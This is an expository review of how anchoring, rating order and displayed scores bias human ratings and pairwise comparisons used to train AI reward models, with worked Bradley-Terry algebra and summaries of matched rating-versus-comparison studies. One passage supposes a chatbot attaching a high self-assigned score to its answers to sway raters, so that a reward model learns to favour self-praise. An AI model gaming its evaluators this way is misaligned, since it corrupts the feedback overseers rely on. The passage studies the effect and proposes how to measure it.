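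The researchers also varied the work involved in disagreeing. Half the annotators only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to supply the correct one. The extra step made people less willing to reject both right and wrong suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A rating screen that lets people confirm a model's score with one click but requires typing to change it could have a similar effect, and nobody would notice without correct answers to compare against.

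This was a large and careful experiment, but it can't show how strongly the suggestions influenced people, because every annotator saw them. The annotators also weren't rating anything, since each figure was either right or wrong. Most usefully for rating work, Beck and colleagues note that studies of AI-suggested labels often measure quality by how well annotators agree, which may overstate it when they have all seen the same suggestion. They also cite earlier evidence that errors are more systematic (*S*) when people correct suggested labels and more random (*N*) when they start from nothing.

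Translation researchers have tried suggesting part of the judgement without the score. In a common method, annotators mark the errors in a translation and then rate it. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had a model mark likely errors first, and people then corrected the marks and chose the final score. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the researchers report the same annotation quality and little automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily). Annotators had no number to copy, but a translation with six highlighted passages may look worse than one with two. The highlights could therefore still change their impression, even if the researchers measured little bias in the marks.

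Other developers show people a complete verdict. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Singapore's government technology agency for testing chatbots that answer questions about topics such as expense claims and staff policy. A language model first labels each answer, for instance as accurate or inaccurate. A person sees that label, with the relevant passages highlighted, and then chooses their own. The tool uses the human labels to select automated judges reliable enough to score the remaining answers.

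Checking an automated judge against reviewers who have seen its labels risks circularity. Suppose the judge is right about 70% of answers, and a reviewer working alone would catch all its mistakes. If the reviewer accepts half of those mistakes when shown the judge's labels, the judge appears to be right 85% of the time. To reduce this bias, Tan and colleagues make reviewers select a label instead of just approving the model's. That seems sensible, but they did not compare it with a version in which reviewers see no label, so its effect is unknown.

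Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, collected scores from people before showing them an automated judge's scores. Their benchmark contains 615 questions from business school cases, and the judge grades each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. To check the judge, three annotators with experience of business school grading wrote their own checklists and scored the answers before seeing the automated checklists and scores.

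On the ten assignments that all three annotators judged, the human and automated scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. Yet after the annotators saw the automated scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own.

The two results measure different things, so they don't necessarily show that people who had disagreed with the machine anchored on its answer once they saw it. The correlation measures whether people and the judge put answers in the same order. A person who gave an answer 60% can reasonably accept 75% from someone with a different checklist, particularly when, as Patel and colleagues point out, the human graders often disagreed with one another. The annotators may also have seen points in the automated checklist that they had overlooked. Ten assignments are too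 few to estimate either figure precisely.

To test for anchoring, the researchers would have needed to show some annotators the real automated score and others the same score raised or lowered by 20 points. If people accepted the altered scores nearly as often, the 96% acceptance rate would be very weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. Without such a comparison, the correlation is better evidence of how well the automated scores match human ones, because people gave their own scores without having seen the automated ones.

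Anchoring can also affect language models used as checkers. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that seven of eight language models gave lower average scores when the prompt presented an answer as a revision with a low prior score.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a score that a model gives its own output. The recommender systems predicted how much people would like someone else's work, and the annotators of company reports checked facts. A chatbot that ends its answer with a score of 9 out of 10 might influence raters less, because people discount self-praise, or more, because the score arrives with the answer and in the same confident tone. Researchers could find out by attaching random scores to a fixed set of answers and measuring the slope of people's ratings against those scores, as Adomavicius and colleagues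 did with jokes. If the slope were near 0.35, raising the stated score by three points would raise people's ratings by about one, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour answers with high self-assigned scores.

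## What the mathematics says comparisons remove

A pairwise comparison removes an anchor's effect if the anchor shifts both answers' scores by the same amount. Only some anchors do this, and a little algebra shows which ones.

### Which shifts cancel

A rater's score for an answer can be written as

score = *b* + *gq* + *c* + ε

Here *q* is the answer's quality. The offset *b* is the rater's leniency, and the gain *g* is the number of points the rater adds for each extra point of quality. A stern rater has a low offset, and one who gives almost everything a 4 or a 5 has a low gain. The context shift *c* is the combined effect of any anchors, and ε is noise that averages zero.

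When one rater judges answers A and B side by side, *b*, *g* and *c* are the same for both, so

score of A − score of B = *g*(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + (ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>B</sub>)

The offset and the context shift have gone. The gain stretches or shrinks the difference, but a positive gain cannot change which answer is ahead. Only noise can. If the rater scored the answers at different times, the context shifts may differ, and their difference stays in the equation:

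score of A − score of B = *g*(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + (ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose a rater with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1 scores two answers, A worth 4.5 and B worth 4.0. The rater sees A just after a run of excellent answers, which lowers its score by 1.0, and sees B later, among ordinary ones. Ignoring noise, A gets 3.5 and B gets 4.0, so the worse answer wins by 0.5. If the rater had judged both straight after the excellent answers, A would have led by 3.5 to 3.0.

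More ratings make this mistake more likely. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single rater would put A ahead 76% of the time without the shift, but only 24% with it. If 25 raters all see the answers in the order that causes the shift, A has the higher average in only about one in 5,000 trials.

The cancellation depends on how people judged the answers, which the dataset's format doesn't show. A developer who turns old ratings into pairs gets a file that looks just like a set of side-by-side choices, but each pair still contains *c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>. If the two ratings came from different people, the pair also contains the difference in their leniency.

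### What a reward model learns from pairs

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If one response leads by a point, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. For a clear recipe scored 2.1 and a muddled one scored −0.4, it predicts that people will choose the clear one 92% of the time.

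Training compares these predictions with people's actual choices. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

using the natural logarithm. If people chose the clear recipe, the loss is only 0.08. If they chose the muddled one, it is 2.58. Training changes the reward model so as to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

Adding 100 to both recipes' scores gives 102.1 and 99.6. The difference is still 2.5, so the prediction and the loss don't change, and training doesn't favour either set of scores. The absolute level is therefore a convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers set it by adding a constant to the reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers would average 0.

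The zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because comparisons are usually between two answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would leave those comparisons unchanged. A tax explanation that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. The same network scores both, so the two numbers aren't completely unrelated, but the training data contains no direct comparison between them.

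The reward model therefore cannot learn a shift that affects both answers in a pair equally, and for the same reason it cannot learn whether either answer is good. Its scores can be used to choose the best of 16 answers to a question, but not to decide whether that answer is good enough to send. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses such as safety gating, in which a system blocks answers that fall below a standard, need an extra step to convert scores into reliable probabilities. That step needs some absolute judgements, such as whether each of a few hundred answers was acceptable, and anchors can affect those judgements if people supply them.

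Comparisons can also leave groups of answers unconnected. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat each item as a point and draw a line between any two items that people have compared. If the lines don't connect all the points, the data can't determine the relative quality of all the items. Suppose raters' standards rise between January and June, and raters compare answers only with others from the same month. The rise cancels within each pair, but a developer could add 2 to the score of every June answer without changing the predicted result of any of these comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the answers improved.

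A few pairs that mix answers from the two months would connect the groups, but only weakly. For a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case total squared error grows with the square of the number of answers when raters compare every pair equally often, and at least as fast as the cube when a single pair links two large groups. This analysis treats each answer's quality as a separate unknown. A reward model takes the text of the answers as input, so it may do better by using features that appear in both groups.

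### What does not cancel

Comparing two answers does not remove the effect of an anchor that influences only one of them. If displayed scores influenced ratings of chatbot answers as strongly as they did ratings of jokes, a displayed score three points too high would raise the rating of the answer beside it by about one point. That is twice the true gap in the example above, so a rater could prefer the worse answer even when seeing both together.

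The same thing happens when an earlier item changes the rater's impression of one answer more than the other. A rater who has read an excellent answer with a worked example may then find B's worked example clumsy but think no less of A, which doesn't have one.

An anchor can also come from inside the pair. Suppose a rater reads A first, and contrast makes B seem worse than it is by *k* times A's lead. The gap between the rater's impressions is then

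(1 + *k*)(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

With *k* = 0.5, the gap seems 50% larger than it is. If the rater's impression of B moves towards A instead, *k* is negative and the gap seems smaller. The better answer stays ahead as long as *k* is above −1. But noise can reverse a smaller gap more easily, so assimilation within a pair can still produce more wrong choices.

Earlier comparisons can also influence later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model, including that preferences are independent of each other and that there are no annotator effects, and notes that real preferences often violate them. For example, a rater who has picked the left-hand answer five times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due. This shifts the comparison toward one side of the screen. Developers can turn that shift into noise by randomizing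 which answer goes on which side, so that neither answer benefits on average.

Changes in gain matter as soon as raters say how much better one answer is, since a run of small differences can make a modest one seem large. Such a judgement can also suffer a context shift of its own. If the rater reports the difference directly, as a single number, the equation becomes

reported difference = *g*(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *c* + ε

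Subtraction cannot remove *c* here because no second number contains the same *c*. A rater who has just reported a difference of 6 may report 3 for the next pair when they would otherwise have reported 2.

Some reward models learn from the size of such differences. Lambert describes a version of the loss, proposed for Meta's Llama 2 models, that subtracts a margin *m* from the difference between the two scores:

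loss = −log [1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub> − *m*)</sup>)]

If the chosen answer has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, the margin is 3, and the reward model must score the chosen answer more than three points higher before the loss falls below 0.69, the loss for a coin toss. Suppose the rejected answer would have received a 3 if it had not followed an excellent one. The margin should then have been 2, so the anchor makes training push the scores a point further apart than it should. According to Lambert, the developers of Llama 3 dropped the margin because it brought diminishing improvements, and the most common practice is to keep only which answer won. This discards the distorted margins, along with any real information about how strong the preference was.

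### What a win leaves out

Without that information, the worse model can win more comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, a 100-point improvement. The other is better by 0.2 points on each of the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 points overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only wins and losses can always find the most preferred model, however many comparisons it has.

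The Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates the size of an improvement from how reliably people choose the improved answer. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain just one comparison for each pair of answers, so they don't directly record how reliably people would make the choice.

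Differences between people create a similar ambiguity. If 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the data show a 60% preference for A, just as they would if all 100 felt equally strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes more generally that populations with very different preferences can produce identical pairwise data.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements, and reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted the labellers' figures for held-out answers with 56% less squared error than one trained on their choices. Some of that advantage may come from the units, since a model trained only on choices is not fitted to dollar amounts.

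This format keeps some of the protection that comparisons give, because a shift in the labeller's impression of both answers still cancels. Some labellers name larger sums than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures by that person's standard deviation. This removes constant differences in gain between labellers, but not changes in a labeller's gain during a session or the influence of the last amount the labeller typed.

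### One bit at a time

A comparison also provides less information than a rating can. It has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If people choose one option 95% of the time, each choice provides about 0.29 bits on average. A seven-point rating can provide up to 2.8 bits and a slider from 0 to 100 up to 6.7, although part of what they record is leniency, anchoring and noise.

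*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) rejects the argument that ratings must be at least as good as comparisons because anyone can convert two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. In its crowd experiments, direct comparisons mostly contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. The argument would hold if people compared two items by scoring each one and subtracting.

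Their theorem compares the two formats with *n* judgements of *d* items in each. The noise has standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub> in a score and σ<sub>o</sub> in a comparison. For comparisons they use the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry in which a rater adds normally distributed noise to the true difference in quality between two items and picks whichever comes out ahead. For each format, they consider the worst-case error of the best possible estimation method, measured as the squared difference between each item's estimated and true quality, averaged over the items.

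For scores, the result is

error per item = *d*σ<sub>c</sub>² / *n*

This is the noise variance of the average of an item's *n*/*d* scores. With 20 answers, 1,900 scores and a σ<sub>c</sub> of 1, each answer gets 95 scores and the variance is 20/1,900, or about 0.01, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.1 points.

The same 1,900 judgements could instead cover each of the 190 possible pairs of answers ten times. Provided *n* is large enough, the error then lies between two multiples of the same expression:

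0.0008κ × *d*σ<sub>o</sub>²/*n* ≤ error per item ≤ (5/κ²) × *d*σ<sub>o</sub>²/*n*

The factor κ depends on how widely the items differ in quality, relative to the noise. If *B* is the largest distance of any item's quality from the average, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, then κ = Φ(2*B*/σ<sub>o</sub>) × (1 − Φ(2*B*/σ<sub>o</sub>)). When items differ greatly, κ is small and the upper limit on the error is high, because one-sided comparisons provide little information about the size of the gap. If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the gap could be three points or ten.

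In both formats, doubling the number of judgements halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each kind of judgement and on the constant in front of the comparison formula, not on the size of the project. If the constant were 4, comparisons would be better whenever the standard deviation of their noise was less than half that of the noise in scores.

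The theorem hardly narrows down the constant. With *B* and σ<sub>o</sub> both equal to 1, the lower limit is about 0.00002 and the upper limit about 10,000. The theorem shows how the error grows but gives almost no indication of where the two formats are equally accurate, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work in their 2015 paper. They gave more useful practical advice in 2014, which was to collect a few judgements in each format on items whose true values are known and measure the noise directly.

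Shah and colleagues mention that comparisons avoid raters' "possibly time-varying" biases, but neither formula includes a context shift. It is easy to add one to the formula for scores. Suppose anchors shift the answers by different amounts, with a variance of τ² across answers. If every rater sees the same order, the formula becomes

error per item = *d*σ<sub>c</sub>²/*n* + τ²

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and collecting more scores cannot bring it below 0.25. With a separate random order for each rater, the error is roughly *d*(σ<sub>c</sub>² + τ²)/*n*, which is 0.013. Shuffling therefore removes nearly all the added error in this example without replacing ratings with comparisons. Comparisons have a much larger advantage over ratings collected in a fixed order, or beside a number shown to every rater, than over shuffled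 ratings.

### When miscalibrated scores beat rankings

Wang and Shah dispute a stronger argument for comparisons, which they describe as a widespread belief among crowdsourcing researchers. The argument is that if raters may use the scale in any way at all, the only useful information in their scores is how each rater ranks the items.

Wang and Shah's simplest case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks the items, so a method that uses only rankings must guess and will be right half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better, because if one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, the higher score only shows which reviewer is more lenient. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule for choosing between the items can beat guessing in every such case.

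A rule that includes some deliberate randomness can. It names the higher-scored item with probability

(1 + *w*(*x*)) / 2

where *x* is the gap between the two scores and *w* is any function that rises with the gap, starts at 0 or above and stays below 1. One choice is *w*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). For scores of 3 and 9 the gap is 6, so *w* is 6/7 and the rule names the item with the 9 with probability (1 + 6/7)/2, or about 0.93.

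That figure is the chance of naming the higher-scored item, not the chance of being right. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item a 9 and the worse one an 8, while a stern reviewer would give them a 4 and a 3.

| Who scores which item | Better item's score | Worse item's score | Chance that the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer scores the better item | 9 | 3 | 0.93 |
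| Stern reviewer scores the better item | 4 | 8 | 0.10 |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 51.4% of the time. Both reviewers would score the better item higher than the worse one, so the better item's lead when the more lenient reviewer scores it (6 points here) must be larger than its deficit when the stricter reviewer does (4 points). A rule that gives more weight to larger gaps therefore gains more accuracy from the first case than it loses in the second. The proof needs no other assumption about the reviewers, so the result holds for any pair who give better items higher scores, however strange their scales.

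An advantage of 1.4 percentage points is tiny. Wang and Shah extend the rule to many reviewers by pairing them off, applying it to each pair and taking a majority vote. If every pair were like the one in the table, about 2,000 reviewers would be needed to choose the better item 82% of the time. The randomness also causes errors when reviewers are well calibrated, because the rule sometimes rejects an item that deserved its higher score. In a simulation with true values between 0 and 1, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers reported the true value, and about 9% fewer when one of them always added 1. Choosing the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and done no better than guessing in the second.

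Wang and Shah's result for longer rankings is closer to how developers might use it. Each reviewer scores two items from a larger set, and the method first follows every reviewer's own ordering. If those orderings don't settle which of two neighbouring items ranks higher, it uses scores from different reviewers. When every possible ranking is equally likely to be the true one, this method is more likely to recover the true ranking exactly than any method that uses only the orderings. The scores therefore contain some information about answers that nobody has compared directly, and a developer who keeps only the comparisons loses that information.

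### When the scale moves

This guarantee holds only if each reviewer's scale stays fixed, and anchoring can shift it. The proof also allows for noise, but only if the noise in every score comes from the same distribution.

Suppose both reviewers in the table see the better item right after an excellent one, which lowers its score by 1.5 points. The lenient reviewer now gives it 7.5 and the stern one gives it 2.5, while the worse item still gets an 8 or a 3. The better item leads by 4.5 points when the lenient reviewer rates it and trails by 5.5 when the stern one does. The rule is then right only 49.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Giving each reviewer a separate random order would at least roughly prevent this, because either item could then follow the excellent one, and the shifts would act like the noise that the proof allows.

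In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady let the scale move by making each score depend on the item's position and on its rank among the items so far. In the simplest version, the item in position *t* gets a score of

*r* / (*t* + 1)

where *r* is its rank among the first *t* items, counting up from the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, because the rater has nothing to compare it with.

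If four answers arrive in the order worst, second best, best, second worst, their scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/5, so the second-worst answer scores lower than the worst one. This happens without noise or any mistake by the rater about which answer is better. Wang and Pananjady prove that if scores depend on position and rank so far, and a better rank always earns a higher score at any given position, then some order of four or more items will reverse at least one pair. Their experiment with circles produced such reversals.

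Careful raters would have the problem too. If a rater is estimating each item's final rank in the whole set, and every order is equally likely, this formula gives the estimates with the smallest expected squared error.

The formula keeps neighbouring items in the right order, so a pair built from two consecutive scores is safer than one built from scores far apart. It also exaggerates the problem for most real ratings, because it assumes a rater who starts with no idea of what good and bad items look like. When raters bring some standard to the session, as the listeners in the speech tests did, the score they give the first answer depends partly on its quality.

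Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their argument because workers who spend little time on each question may give scores that disagree with their own rankings. They had peer review in mind, where a reviewer may spend hours on a paper. Much AI feedback comes from people who judge one answer after another, spending a few minutes on each, so Wang and Shah's proof is a weaker argument for keeping ratings there than in peer review.

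## Studies that collect ratings and comparisons of the same items

In theory, a comparison removes any shift that affects both items equally. Researchers can check how much comparisons help in practice by having people judge the same items in both formats. They usually convert the ratings into pairs, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and see which format had fewer errors, took less time, led to more agreement or produced a better reward model. Anchoring could contribute to any difference they find, but so could noise, ties and changes in what raters pay attention to.

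### Seven crowd tasks

Alongside their theorem, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 online workers in each. They randomly assigned each worker to either score items or compare them. In one experiment, workers either estimated how much of a box each circle filled or picked the larger of two circles. The researchers then converted each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

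| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
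| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image-search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had less error and took less time in every task. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" in those two rows is how often workers disagreed with one another. A low figure there could reflect a shared bias as easily as good judgement.

The time savings are less impressive than they look because workers comparing items in pairs probably had half as many answers to give. Comparisons of circles, ages, piano notes and search results took roughly half as long, as expected if a comparison takes about as much time as a score. Only the spelling and distance tasks seem to have gone much faster per answer, and the tagline comparisons may have been slower.

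Ties may explain some of the smaller gaps in error. If workers gave both photographs the same age in 11% of neighbouring pairs, counting each tie as half an error would raise the error rate from 13% to 17%. Ties don't explain the gap for distances, because 88% of the pairs would have to be ties.

Anchoring doesn't explain the distance result well either. Both estimates in a pair came from the same worker, so leniency cancels out. A pull towards the previous answer shrinks the gap between consecutive estimates but doesn't reverse their order. Suppose a worker has just answered 1,000 miles and thinks the next distance is 800. With a pull of 8%, the worker writes 816, still less than 1,000. Noise is a more likely cause, because many people have only a vague idea of how far apart two cities are, and their errors can easily exceed the difference between two distances.

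Shah and colleagues fitted statistical models to the data and found that comparisons gave more accurate final estimates than ratings in tasks where the comparisons had low enough noise, consistent with the theorem.

### Ties and reversals with chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, applied the same design to 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the paired answers. The researchers combined three workers' judgements for each item and converted the ratings into preferences between paired answers. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons more often than they matched.

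| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The paper's text gives the disagreement as 58% for people, but this table gives 59.4%. The text seems to have swapped the figures for people and GPT-3.5, which did the same task. Most of the disagreement involved ties, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%.

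Some of those ties come from how the ratings were collected. Workers comparing answers were told to use the "equally good/bad" option sparingly, while people rating answers one at a time couldn't know they were creating a tie. They also gave many answers a perfect 7, which left no room to separate two good ones. The reversals are harder to dismiss. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

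To judge how much the format matters, one has to know how often two groups of people using the same format would disagree. Bansal and colleagues report something close to this for comparisons. They checked one worker's choice against the combined choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table is 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. A rating and a comparison therefore agreed about as well as two comparisons did. However, the 63.1% figure combines three workers on both sides, which should have produced higher agreement than checking a single worker. Format therefore probably has some effect, but a far smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

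Individual annotators are often inconsistent even when they use only one format. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two widely used feedback datasets routinely gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### Different qualities or different anchors

Bansal and colleagues think that raters weigh different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. They asked people to explain their judgements of 50 pairs. For one pair, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of rules, and both answers broke several of them. People who rated the answers separately gave the first one 4, 4 and 5, and the second one 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more rules. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One said it made more sense, and another found the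 first boring.

This explanation of that pair is plausible, but the raters and comparers were different people, so their tastes may have differed. The difference between ratings and comparisons also doesn't always run in the same direction. In the paper's abstract, raters rewarded dense answers and comparers cared about accuracy, but in this example the comparers liked the dense answer and the raters marked it down.

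The researchers also tried a third format, in which people saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the plain comparisons had. Replacing numbers with choices therefore can't be the main source of the disagreement. Perhaps the second answer acted as an anchor and changed how good the first one seemed, or perhaps it drew attention to a quality that people had overlooked. Noise could also explain most of the disagreement, and a second round of separate ratings from new people would have shown how much was due to noise.

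Anchoring on the previous item probably played only a small part. In the reversed pairs, the two ratings differed by 1.28 points on average. The effect that Mathur and colleagues found in translation scores would amount to perhaps a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, too little to reverse most of these pairs. GPT-3.5 scored each answer independently, so it had no previous answer to anchor on, but its ratings and comparisons still disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. Results from a language model may not carry over to people, but they show that this much inconsistency can arise without any sequence effect.

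The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When they rated answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, effectively the same given that each win rate has a standard error of about two points. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the advantage of training on them.

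### Reward models trained on matched human data

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected human ratings and comparisons of the same answers and trained reward models on these judgements. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
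|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength of preference used as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength of preference used as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment to the model's parameters | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons did about equally well. Their 0.3-point gap is smaller than the sampling error on a test of this size. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so even one-point gaps warrant some caution. With that caveat, comparisons matched ratings only when training used the raters' statements of how much better one answer was. The version trained only on which answer won, which is closest to common practice, scored lowest.

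The weighted version multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the strength *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −*m* log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Weighting pairs by preference strength is a fairly safe way to use a number that an anchor may have distorted. If a rater has just seen a run of pairs in which one response was far better, and so calls a large difference "better" instead of "much better", the pair counts for two thirds as much as it should, but training still pushes the two scores apart. When strength is used as a margin, the same mistake changes how far apart the scores have to be.

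Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into pairs and used them in place of the real comparisons. When they further trained the model already trained on ratings, the converted pairs left its score at 92.9, while the real comparisons raised it to 93.7. The converted pairs added little new information because the model had already been trained on those ratings. A fairer test used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot had not been trained on either dataset before. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an automated judge, it scored 52.8 after training on the real comparisons and 47.7 after training on the converted ratings.

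One reason is that ratings can miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. Annotators can't record a difference of a third of a point on a five-point scale, so this result could arise without anchoring.

The design also makes the dataset a poor test of anchoring. Annotators rated both answers before comparing them, so someone who had just given the first a 4 and the second a 3 would have felt some pressure to prefer the first. That pressure may help explain why the correlation between preferences and rating differences was as high as 0.90. The ratings were also partly protected from anchoring, as comparisons are, because the annotator rated both answers after seeing the same earlier items. Ratings of isolated answers, given hours apart, might have trained a worse model.

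### The order of the two answers

Annotators for Wang and colleagues compared about 9,100 pairs of answers, preferring the second answer in 41.6% of them and the first in 36.5%. This 5.1-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Most of it came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

The researchers suggest two explanations. People may favour the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written the second answer more often. The helpfulness ratings don't show which explanation is right. Annotators rated the second answer 5.4 points higher, but they did so with both answers in view, so reading order could have affected these ratings too.

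Separate ratings are a better check, and the table from Bansal and colleagues includes them. People who compared the answers chose the second in 37.1% of pairs and the first in 32.0%. When people rated each answer by itself, the second scored higher in 30.0% of pairs and the first in 29.1%, so the second answers don't seem to have been much better. This fits a preference for the last answer, but with only 500 pairs, the 5.1-point gap in the comparisons could easily be chance.

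*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a lean in the opposite direction. Each of the 15 art experts who compared paintings side by side chose painting A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. The better painting may often have been on the A side. But experts in the same field judged the same pairs, so the placement of the paintings can't fully explain the differences between those experts.

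Developers don't need to know the direction of an order effect in advance if they randomise the order. The simplest way to measure the effect is to show the same pairs to different people in both orders and see how often the winner changes.

### Matched studies from 2025 and 2026

In most matched studies, comparing differs from rating in two ways, because people see two items at once and choose between them instead of scoring each one. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated these changes. Professional translators judged machine translations in three formats: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, or only saying which of two was better. In the first two formats, the researchers calculated a score from the number and severity of the errors. The same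 three people judged each translation in every format.

| Format | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Error marking, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Error marking, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Choosing the better translation raised alpha only slightly. The largest gain came from keeping the detailed scoring and showing a second translation as well, which suggests that much of the benefit of comparisons comes from seeing both items.

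Side-by-side marking also made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw them together. But consistency also rose from 27% to 47% between translations that never appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. The translators also did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of practice may explain some of the rise.

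Raters marked GPT-4's German translations twice, once beside another system's translations and once beside human translations. GPT-4's average score was −0.29 beside the other system and −0.31 beside the human translations (lower is better), so the other translation made almost no difference. However, both sets of translations were about as good as GPT-4's, and a contrast effect would be much easier to see beside a terrible translation.

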